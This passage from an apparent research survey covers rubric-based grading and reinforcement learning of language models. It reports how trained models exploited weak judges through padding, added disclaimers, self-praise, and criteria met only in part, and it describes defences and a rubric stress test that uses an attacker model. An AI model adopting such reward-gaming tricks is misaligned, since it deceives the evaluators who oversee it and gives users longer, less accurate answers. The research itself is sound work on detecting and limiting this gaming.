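| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel was rejecting nearly two-thirds of the apparent new progress. The researchers repeated that run with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model. Both started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

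The rate was already high at the first measurement, mostly because of the weak judge's ordinary mistakes. The rise is more worrying, but part of it may come from the judge's inconsistency. Its verdict on a borderline criterion can flip from pass to fail and back, and each return to a pass counts as new credit. Once a model stops improving, these flips make up a larger share of the new credit, so the rate could rise even if the model has learned no new ways to fool the judge.

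The scores are better evidence that training went wrong. In the medical run with the weak judge, the judge's score kept rising until the end, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria, the model peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

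Grading every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper sign that training should stop. They showed the model each rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\right]$$

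Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer, and the researchers adjust for the answer's length. The gap moves towards 0 as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

When the untrained model was shown the medical rubrics in this test, the panel gave it a surprisingly high score of 0.75, about twice the weak-judge run's best score without them. The model could already meet most of the criteria but couldn't predict which ones would be on the list.

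### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 verdicts in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each mistake, leaving out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. They fell into three kinds, which the shoe shop could also run into:

| What the judge does | Share | Criterion | Reply that the judge wrongly passes |
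|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "States the 30-day window and explains how to start a return" | Gives the window only |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Warns that the shop refuses late returns" | "Please start your return soon" |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | "States that the 30 days run from delivery" | States that they run from the order date |

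All of these are judge errors, because the judge's instructions were to fail any criterion the answer didn't fully meet. Changing the rubric could still prevent some of them. For example, if the shop split the first criterion in two, the judge would grade each requirement separately.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model seems to have found more and more chances to exploit the same few kinds of error. The sorting can't show how often the panel was wrong, because GPT-5.4, which did the sorting, was also on the panel and was told to treat every case as the training judge's mistake.

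### Better by the rubric and worse without it

To look for rubric errors, the researchers had the three panel models compare answers to 500 prompts from the original model and the model trained in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

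A weak judge can't explain this reversal, since the same three models graded the same answers both times. The grades without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
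| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The model learned to write longer answers because they scored better, whereas researchers added the filler themselves in the earlier padding tests.

A stronger training judge reduced the damage. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons when the grader had no rubric.

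### Does the rubric-free grade deserve to count as the intent?

These results show a rubric error only if the rubric-free grade is closer to the intended standard than the rubric is, which isn't obvious. The graders didn't have each prompt's rubric, but their instructions named the first five qualities in the table and described what low, middling and high scores mean for each. Under those instructions, an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong should also score below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The instructions are close to a rubric themselves, and they favour the kind of answer the original model wrote.

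Concision fell by far the most. If nothing else had fallen, the result might only mean that the two sets of instructions weight length differently. Some patients would gladly read a longer answer that covers more possibilities.

The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because a false medical claim isn't a matter of taste. But the graders' scale counts errors, so that an answer with one or two scores 5 and an answer with five or more scores 1. An answer nearly three times as long will tend to score lower even if each claim is just as reliable. The model probably made more claims without becoming much less reliable on each one. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, the number of false claims tended to rise with the rubric score (a correlation of 0.18), but the share of claims that were false did not (−0.03). A patient still has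 more false claims to act on, so the lower grade seems to me a fair measure of harm, but not of what the model knows.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment in medicine, with a similar result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, then graded it on HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

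Length alone doesn't account for the fall. A version of the model trained with half the response limit wrote answers 42% shorter and still scored only 27.1.

When the science answers are graded without a rubric, the result depends heavily on which model is the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the original model's answers in about 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 90%. The evidence that training made the answers worse is therefore fairly strong in medicine but inconclusive in science. Having physicians and scientists compare a few hundred pairs would help more than adding another model as a judge.

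### Criteria that reward including something

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the decline by rewarding additions and rarely penalising them. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that forbid something, or require the judge to check that claims are true, carried 8.6%.

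The imbalance makes sense because a rubric can list the facts a good answer needs but not every possible mistake. When a model trains on such a rubric, adding another fact, warning or heading carries little risk of a lower grade.

The results fit this explanation. During training, the share of criteria rewarding inclusion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. For a given prompt, longer answers also tended to meet more of the criteria that reward inclusion (correlation 0.53), but not more of the others.

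This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Every medical run used the same mix of criteria, so none shows what a different mix would have done. Length, the number of claims and the rubric score all rose during training, so they would be correlated even if none caused the others.

The comparison with HealthBench doesn't settle the question either. The researchers link the milder effects they found on HealthBench to its more balanced criteria, which put 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults. But the overall grade, which was given without a rubric, also fell less on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24. The balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain that smaller drop, because the model never trained on them and the graders weren't given them.

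*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by changing the reward. With the standard reward, the trained model beat the original in only 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons on medical prompts. Giving more weight to the criteria about faults raised this to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, raised it to only 4.3%. A model chose the new weights, so a larger increase might have helped more, but the imbalance in weights doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

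They had much more success with a reward that checks every sentence:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, and $P$ is the share of its sentences that are both true and needed to meet a criterion. If a reply from the shoe shop meets every criterion but only four of its ten sentences are true and needed, the reward is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4, or 0.57. Training with this reward raised the win rate to 68.0% and cut the average answer from about 9,200 characters to 3,500. The share of criteria met fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%.

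This supports the idea that unpenalised additions cause much of the decline. The win rate somewhat overstates the success, because the graders used the Scale AI study's rubric-free instructions, which call for the same accuracy and concision that the new reward encourages. The model still won 84.8% of comparisons when the graders used different instructions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the loss to adding up the points. In a sum, a reminder to drink water can make up for a missing emergency referral. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion but sorted the criteria into a few groups, and a group earned points only if the answer met all of its criteria. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. These changes recovered 32% to 38% of the loss, so adding up the points is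 probably one of several causes.

### A testbed with known judge errors

All these studies have to infer what the judge gets wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this in June 2026 by adding an error themselves. Their reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen trick in the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The four tricks were using particular words, adding a blessing, praising the answer itself and using a particular three-part layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each trick on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct.

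The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the trick had become common among the top-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the trick was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Dataset | Trick | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
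|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the model found a trick sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. This makes sense because training reinforces everything in a good answer, including parts that did not make it good, such as a closing blessing. There were only six runs, but the probability of the order matching the prediction in both datasets by chance is 1 in 36.

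Some of the tricks seriously hurt the model's performance. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the training logs, without the clean scores, and estimates when exploitation began. The better version's estimate was within 16 steps of the actual start in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other, where the three-part layout spread slowly. The comparison covers only runs in which the model had learned a trick, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

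The testbed makes one error visible, but the "clean" judge still has whatever biases it had before. The added errors are cruder than most natural ones. A developer who reads a few answers would soon notice a model that keeps praising itself, but might miss one that meets only half of a compound criterion. The results show how a model finds a known weakness, but not how many weaknesses an ordinary judge has.

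### Rubric Dropout

A model can exploit a criterion more easily if satisfying it earns points at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. The same remaining criteria applied to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores stayed comparable. For example, if a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organised", it earns those points only on the steps that keep that criterion.

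In this study, from August 2026, GPT-4o mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger second judge. Both graded answers to prompts from outside the training data every 20 steps. Without dropout, the second judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the second judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

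| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

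Dropout helped in most cases, and the gains in science were large. The medical gains are less certain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated one setting, the medium-sized medical model with 50% dropped, and the second run scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%. The second score is no better than the score without dropout, so the largest medical gain in the table may be luck.

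Dropout mostly slows the decline and does little to raise the peak. The largest science model peaked at 67.5% without dropout, well above the 57.4% it averaged late in training with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop near the peak. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't, since it needs almost no extra computation and doesn't require knowing when to stop.

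Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons. The 2.8-point gain again came from the medium-sized medical model, but in the earlier pair of runs for that model, dropping groups did 1.1 points worse.

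Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. No matter how often the shoe shop dropped some of its four criteria, its chatbot would never earn credit for giving the right number of days. The shop would have to repair the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* does, and could then use dropout as well.

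## TradeoffBench: rubrics that do not settle which answer is better

Judge errors and rubric errors are possible only when a rubric, applied correctly, gives a definite verdict, and some rubrics don't give one. A developer may list what a good answer should do without saying how much each item counts, then ask a judge which of two answers is better. If each answer does better on a different item, the list can't settle the question, but a judge may pick a winner anyway. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) calls this silent value completion. The choice depends on a view about what matters more, which neither the rubric nor the judge has stated. The paper introduces a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to measure how often this happens.

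Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when a model chooses a meaning for an ambiguous word, its own values can likewise replace the user's while the result looks neutral. Comparing several models' answers can reveal such a choice, which is hidden when the user sees only one confident verdict.

### A verdict that every allowed weighting supports

Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. Each meets two of the four criteria:

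| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows both weightings, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer. The four criteria are compatible, since "Take the bus for $2. Walking is free but slower" meets them all. But the judge has to choose between A and B, and neither meets all four.

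To test whether a rubric supports a verdict, Pan and colleagues calculate the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{gap}(w) = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $x_k$ is 1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. The rubric supports A only if the gap is above 0 for every allowed weighting, and B only if the gap is below 0 for every allowed weighting. In either case, everyone who accepts the rubric would have to pick the same answer, however they weighed its criteria. In the travel example the gap runs from −0.40 to 0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer.

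If a rubric allows any positive weights, the test reduces to what economists call Pareto dominance. One answer beats another only if it scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none.

A little more information about the weights can settle some cases without exact numbers. Suppose the shoe shop decides only that stating the correct return window matters at least as much as explaining how to start a return, and at least as much as having a friendly tone. A friendly reply that states the window beats a brusque one that only explains how to start a return, because the window counts for at least as much as the explanation and the tone adds something. But a reply that only states the window doesn't clearly beat a friendly one that only explains how to start a return, because the window needs more than half the total weight to win and its share could be anything from a third upwards.

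### Picking a winner against instructions

TradeoffBench uses tasks that a program can check, such as adding numbers. Its five criteria are whether an answer is correct, includes two required facts, follows a format, stays within a word limit and contains a particular word. One task asks whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers correctly choose 66, but one includes both required facts and exceeds the word limit, while the other is short and omits a required fact.

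In the main experiment, the judges saw only a list of which answer was ahead on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so they couldn't make mistakes by misreading an answer. The prompt included the Pareto rule and instructions to report conflicts as undetermined, and not to invent weights or choose the answer that was ahead on most criteria.

Six open models judged 4,200 pairs without reasoning, meaning that they didn't work through intermediate steps before answering. All six were right on every one of the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and the 289 pairs that were level throughout. On the 1,345 conflicts, they often picked a winner:

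| Model | Conflicts where it picked a winner | Picked the same answer when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 |

These are ordinary judge errors, because the prompt contained a rule for conflicts and the models broke it. All 577 picks that stayed with the same answer when the order was swapped favoured the answer that was ahead on more criteria, which is the method the prompt had prohibited. But those are only about a quarter of the 2,233 picks in the table, and most of the others depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B chose the first answer in both orders on 766 conflicts, so its 81% mostly reflects a bias towards the first answer.

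Enabling reasoning nearly eliminated the errors in a separate experiment. Three models judged every possible pattern of results on five criteria, 180 of which are conflicts. With different orders, layouts and repeats, they made 9,720 judgments of conflicts in each setting. They picked a winner twice with reasoning enabled and 2,075 times, or 21%, with it disabled. With reasoning, they also got every control right, so they weren't answering "undetermined" each time. In one of the two errors, the model overlooked an entry in the list. In the other, it acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but still sided with the majority.

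### When nobody has written a rule for conflicts

Pan and colleagues tested how OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, with reasoning enabled, judges conflicting pairs with and without a clear rule. They gave it the full text of 200 pairs in both orders, or 400 cases. When the prompt included the Pareto rule, the model never picked a winner. They then removed the rule and asked for a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict. The model could explain its choice or answer "undetermined".

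It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts (44%). It stated what decided its choice in 52 of them, and its wording was unclear in five. In the other 119 (29.8% of all conflicts), it gave no premise that would justify the choice. Its own verdicts on the criteria showed a conflict every time, so it hadn't missed the conflict.

The model seems to have judged the answers by counting criteria. It picked a winner in 5% of cases where each answer was ahead on one criterion, 66% where the split was two to one, and 96% where it was four to one. When the split was uneven and the model picked a winner, it always picked the answer that was ahead on more criteria.

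Counting the criteria each answer meets is a reasonable default for an unweighted list, and many people would do the same. It goes wrong when some criteria matter much more than others. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, an incorrect answer about the capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. TradeoffBench likewise counts a correct answer as one criterion and a required word as another. A developer who sees only the winner may never learn that the judge counted criteria, and so may not know to object.

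The 29.8% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the tasks are artificial, the researchers selected conflicts, and the prompt permitted an explanation without requiring one. In 52 of the 119 cases, the model wrote no explanation, so asking for a sentence on the deciding trade-off might eliminate many of these cases. GPT-6.1-sol stated a premise more often when judging real chatbot answers. It did so in 29 of the 36 cases where it picked a winner despite a conflict, though this test covered only 73 pairs.

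Stating a rule also doesn't help if the judge fails to notice the conflict. For 23 of the real pairs, four people had agreed on which answer was ahead on each criterion, and each answer was ahead on at least one. Given the Pareto rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and three smaller models did so in 54% to 86% of theirs. The models followed the rule, but they had scored the criteria differently from the people, so one answer appeared to be ahead on every criterion.

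### The same rule with somebody else's scores

A verdict can follow from the rubric and still be wrong for the person it is meant to represent. Pan and colleagues tested this without using a model as judge. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also give an overall preference.

The researchers applied the Pareto rule to one rater's own scores on the three criteria and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. They then replaced those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, leaving the rule and the overall preference unchanged. On the 2,707 comparisons that both versions decided, the number of cases where the rule disagreed with the overall preference rose from 16 (0.6%) to 780 (28.8%).

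Averaging did not cause the effect, because on a smaller set of 2,175 comparisons, disagreement was higher with one other rater's scores (29.9%) than with the average (27.1%). Using a rater's own scores reduced errors for 73 of the 80 raters and increased them for none.

The 0.6% may be too low, though, because someone who already prefers an answer may score it higher on every criterion, and their scores will then predict their preference very well. The 28.8% mostly avoids this problem and is a better guide to what happens when a judge scores answers on someone else's behalf.

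Raters who agree on the criteria can also disagree about which answer is better. All four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted on 23 pairs, and on seven of those, at least two raters preferred opposite answers overall. This never happened on the 50 pairs where all four agreed that one answer was ahead or that the two were level. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if people score answers alike and weigh the criteria differently.

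Experts disagree about single criteria as well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so correcting for how strict each physician is would remove little of the disagreement. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That remainder includes careless slips as well as real differences of opinion.

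The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases would therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because these problems explained about 3% of the variation in it.

So there may be no single intended standard to recover. If two physicians disagree about whether a reply explains the danger clearly enough, no rewording of the rubric will make its grade match both judgments. One will consider a passing grade correct and the other will consider it a false accept, so the rubric's owner has to decide whose judgment it should follow.

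### The cost of leaving cases undecided

Pan and colleagues propose separating three things that a single verdict combines. First, a program reports which verdicts the rubric supports. If the developer needs a winner in cases the rubric doesn't settle, they add a premise about the trade-off and record it. Finally, they compare the decisions with the judgments of the people whose views the rubric should reflect.

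Human raters also need a way to express indecision. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, forcing raters to choose one captures less information than letting them mark both. A clearly defined "maybe" option also solves the problem.

The price is a pile of undecided cases. Pan and colleagues measured it on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on task performance, communication, interaction, and trust and safety, and then chose an overall winner. The rules in the table use each person's own scores for 30,425 comparisons:

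| Rule | Comparisons decided | Decisions against the person's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto rule | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Each criterion has 20–40% of the weight | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Each criterion has exactly 25% | 87.8% | 1.9% |

The second rule lets three criteria outweigh one, because even if the one has 40% of the weight, the other three have 60%. A developer who doesn't want safety outweighed so easily can allow it up to 55%. The other three might then have only 45%, so the 238 comparisons in which safety favored one answer and the other three criteria favored the other become undecided again.

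Each added premise lets the rule decide more cases, but those decisions are riskier than the earlier ones. The decisions added by the second rule went against the person's preference 3.9% of the time, and the further ones added by equal weighting did so 13% of the time (263 of 2,002). Counting criteria still predicted these people's preferences fairly well. It might do worse with a judge's scores in place of their own.

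The Pareto rule left 6,693 comparisons undecided, but in 2,287 of them, about a third, the person had no overall preference either. The cases where the person had a preference and the rule did not decide made up about 14% of all comparisons. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A developer comparing two chatbots can leave those cases out or have people review them, but a shop replying to a customer has to pick one of the two replies.

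### Rubrics that already have weights

Many rubrics, including HealthBench's, fix numerical weights. The weighted sum then determines the winner unless the scores are exactly equal, and a judge that only marks the criteria has no trade-offs to resolve. This is a good objection to treating silent value completion as a problem for every rubric. It applies less to a judge that reads a checklist and then gives one overall score, as on WildBench.

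But if the weights are fixed, the choice is made by whoever picked them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls weights "a testable claim about relative importance". When Qi and colleagues compared experts' weights with a simulated panel's view of importance, the two matched only weakly.

*Not All Criteria Matter* kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same, but replaced equal weights with weights calculated from GPT-4.1's pairwise comparisons of which criterion was more important. Accuracy on labelled preferences rose by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points on six benchmarks, including from 77.1% to 79.5% on RubricBench. The researchers chose some settings separately for each benchmark, which may inflate the gains slightly. The weights make the trade-offs explicit, but they still depend on GPT-4.1's judgement of what matters more.

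In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026), Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues found that better-informed weights did not detectably bring an AI system's grades closer to human grades. They asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each part of a thesis. The supervisors' average weights differed from the system's defaults by as much as 16 percentage points. When the researchers regraded 80 theses with supervisors' weights, the system's average deviation from the human grades fell only from 11.18% to 10.85% with the best of four versions, which could easily be chance. Two supervisors grading the same thesis differed by 4.44%.

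One possible reason is that a thesis often scores about the same on every criterion. If it gets 80% on all of them, every weighting gives it 80%. Weights matter only when a thesis's scores differ across criteria, and Gursahaney and colleagues do not establish how often that happened here.

Averaging over many tasks can hide the effect of weights as well. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, at least four experienced bankers had to agree on each rubric's weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. Replacing these with equal weights, or with 1, 9, 25 and 100, left GPT-5.4 in first place and moved no model by more than one position. The two models that swapped places under some alternatives had scored 53.6% and 53.2%. The grades on individual tasks, which training uses, may still have changed.

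Rankings are less stable when many competitors have similar scores. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard that ranks more than 4,500 models by their average score across several benchmarks, so its weights apply to whole tests rather than criteria. Moderate changes to the weights produced a different leader 19% of the time. The usual leader ranked only 441st in mathematics.

Developers can also try to infer weights from people's choices. Pan and colleagues did this for the 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier conflicts per rater to rule out weightings that didn't fit the rater's choices. This decided 110 more comparisons, but of the 106 with a clear preference, 16 were decided wrongly (15%). For two raters, no weighting fitted all the choices. They may have been inconsistent or following a rule that no weighted sum can express, such as never preferring an untruthful answer.

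The shoe shop's weights contain a trade-off that nobody there chose. Suppose the first criterion now requires the correct return window and keeps its 5 points. A reply that gives only the window then scores the same as a friendly one that explains how to start a return but leaves the window out, because 3 + 2 = 5. If the shop wants the reply with the window to score higher, it has to raise that weight to at least 6. If nothing else should make up for a wrong window, the shop needs a veto, which the test over weightings doesn't cover.

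## A stress test of one rubric from start to finish

An evaluator can combine the methods described so far to test a single rubric. Suppose the shoe shop wants to compare chatbots using the five criteria below. The shop lets customers return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery. Customers start the return on their orders page and pay the postage. The shop's numbers in this example are invented.

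| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the customer has 30 days to return the shoes | +4 |
| Explains how to start a return | +3 |
| Mentions what condition the shoes must be in | +2 |
| Has a friendly tone | +1 |
| Blames the customer | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 10, and the shop treats a score of 0.8 or more as high.

### Writing down the intent

The owner first writes a sentence that doesn't mention the criteria: a customer who follows the reply should be able to return her shoes if the policy allows it, and shouldn't expect anything the shop won't do. People who check replies by hand will judge them by this sentence instead of the rubric.

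She and a colleague then separately mark 40 real replies as acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on 34, settle four more by talking, and set the last two aside as disputed. People tend to revise their standards as they grade, so it is better to do this before the test than halfway through it.

Eight of the 38 settled replies go into the judge's instructions as examples, and the other 30 stay out to test the judge. Examples often help, but not always. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash five graded examples for marking college chemistry answers, and its accuracy over 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

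The effect also depends on which model does the grading. When Huynh and colleagues added examples and context to the instructions for grading word choice in pupils' essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.452 to 0.554, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

### Setting up the judge

Autorubric is free software for grading with rubrics, and its safeguards make a useful checklist. It sends each criterion to the judge separately, shuffles the options on multiple-choice criteria, and requires a written reason for every verdict. It can also combine votes from several judges, and it lets a judge answer that it can't assess a criterion.

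The last safeguard can distort the score. Suppose the judge declines to assess the first criterion because it doesn't have the returns policy, but the reply meets the other three positive criteria. The reply scores 6/6, or 1, if the software skips the unassessed criterion, and 6/10 if it counts that criterion as failed. The shop should give the judge the policy and send any reply the judge still can't assess to a person.

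A study from the research organisation RAND gives evidence against making the set-up too elaborate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded answers. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. Of the other four, one had a model rewrite the rubric, one split it into weighted sub-criteria, one graded listed items one at a time, and one tuned the prompt automatically. Across five models and the four sets of answers, the single prompt had the lowest error in 14 of 20 comparisons and tied for lowest in another.

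The study's headline figure, a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders, is weaker evidence for simplicity. Those graders also used a single prompt but ran on weaker models, so the improvement mostly reflects the better model.

Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a text had followed instructions. Its agreement with people was 0.167 when it saw all the questions at once and 0.464 when it saw them separately, but a single overall score did better than either, at 0.536. The two studies are therefore less opposed than they seem. Breaking up an overall judgment often hurts, but when the criteria are already separate, judging them separately can help. Three smaller models in the RAND study also did better when they judged one item at a time, on biology questions with up to 22 listed items.

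Neither study settles the matter for the shop, because both used models that are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that no set of safeguards suited every judge. Their default settings raised accuracy over a bare set-up by 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas switching between those two judges changed it by 41 points. So the shop should choose a good judge first, then compare separate verdicts with the alternative on its 30 held-back replies. If the two do about equally well, separate verdicts are more useful here because a reason for each makes mistakes easier to trace.

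### Writing the test replies

The shop needs three kinds of reply:

- An attacker model reads the policy and the rubric and writes 200 replies that should score well but fail the owner's intent.
- Staff damage 40 good replies in ways that should lower the grade, such as changing "unworn" to "worn".
- Staff and several chatbots write 50 good replies that are unusual in some way, and a person confirms that each is good before the judge sees it.

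One of the unusual replies gives the deadline as a date, and another starts the return for the customer instead of explaining how. The people checking replies by hand shouldn't know the scores or which replies are attacks, because they will tend to find tricks if they expect them.

### Counting the successful attacks

Of the 200 attacks, 60 score 0.8 or more. A checker model reads those 60 and flags 40 as falling short of the intent. Accepting all 40 flags would give a success rate of 40/200, or 20%. Roy and colleagues calculate their fool rate this way.

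The shop checks the checker instead. A person reads 20 of the 40 flagged replies, chosen at random, and confirms that 15 are bad (75%). The same person reads all 20 unflagged replies and finds 2 more bad ones. The corrected estimate is

$$40 \times 0.75 + 2 = 32, \qquad \frac{32}{200} = 16\%$$

Nobody read the other 20 flagged replies, so the true number of successful attacks among these 200 could plausibly be from 25 to 36. The 200 attacks are only a sample of what this attacker might write, so its general success rate could be from about 10% to 22%. Reading the remaining 20 replies would settle the count in about an hour, but narrowing the range for the general success rate would require more attacks.

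### Why 16% is not the ordinary error rate

The 16% is how often one attacker succeeds when it tries to fool the rubric. The shop has to grade some ordinary replies to find out how often the rubric misgrades them.

Suppose 820 of 1,000 ordinary replies score high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct such a figure for grading mistakes, using a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

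$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

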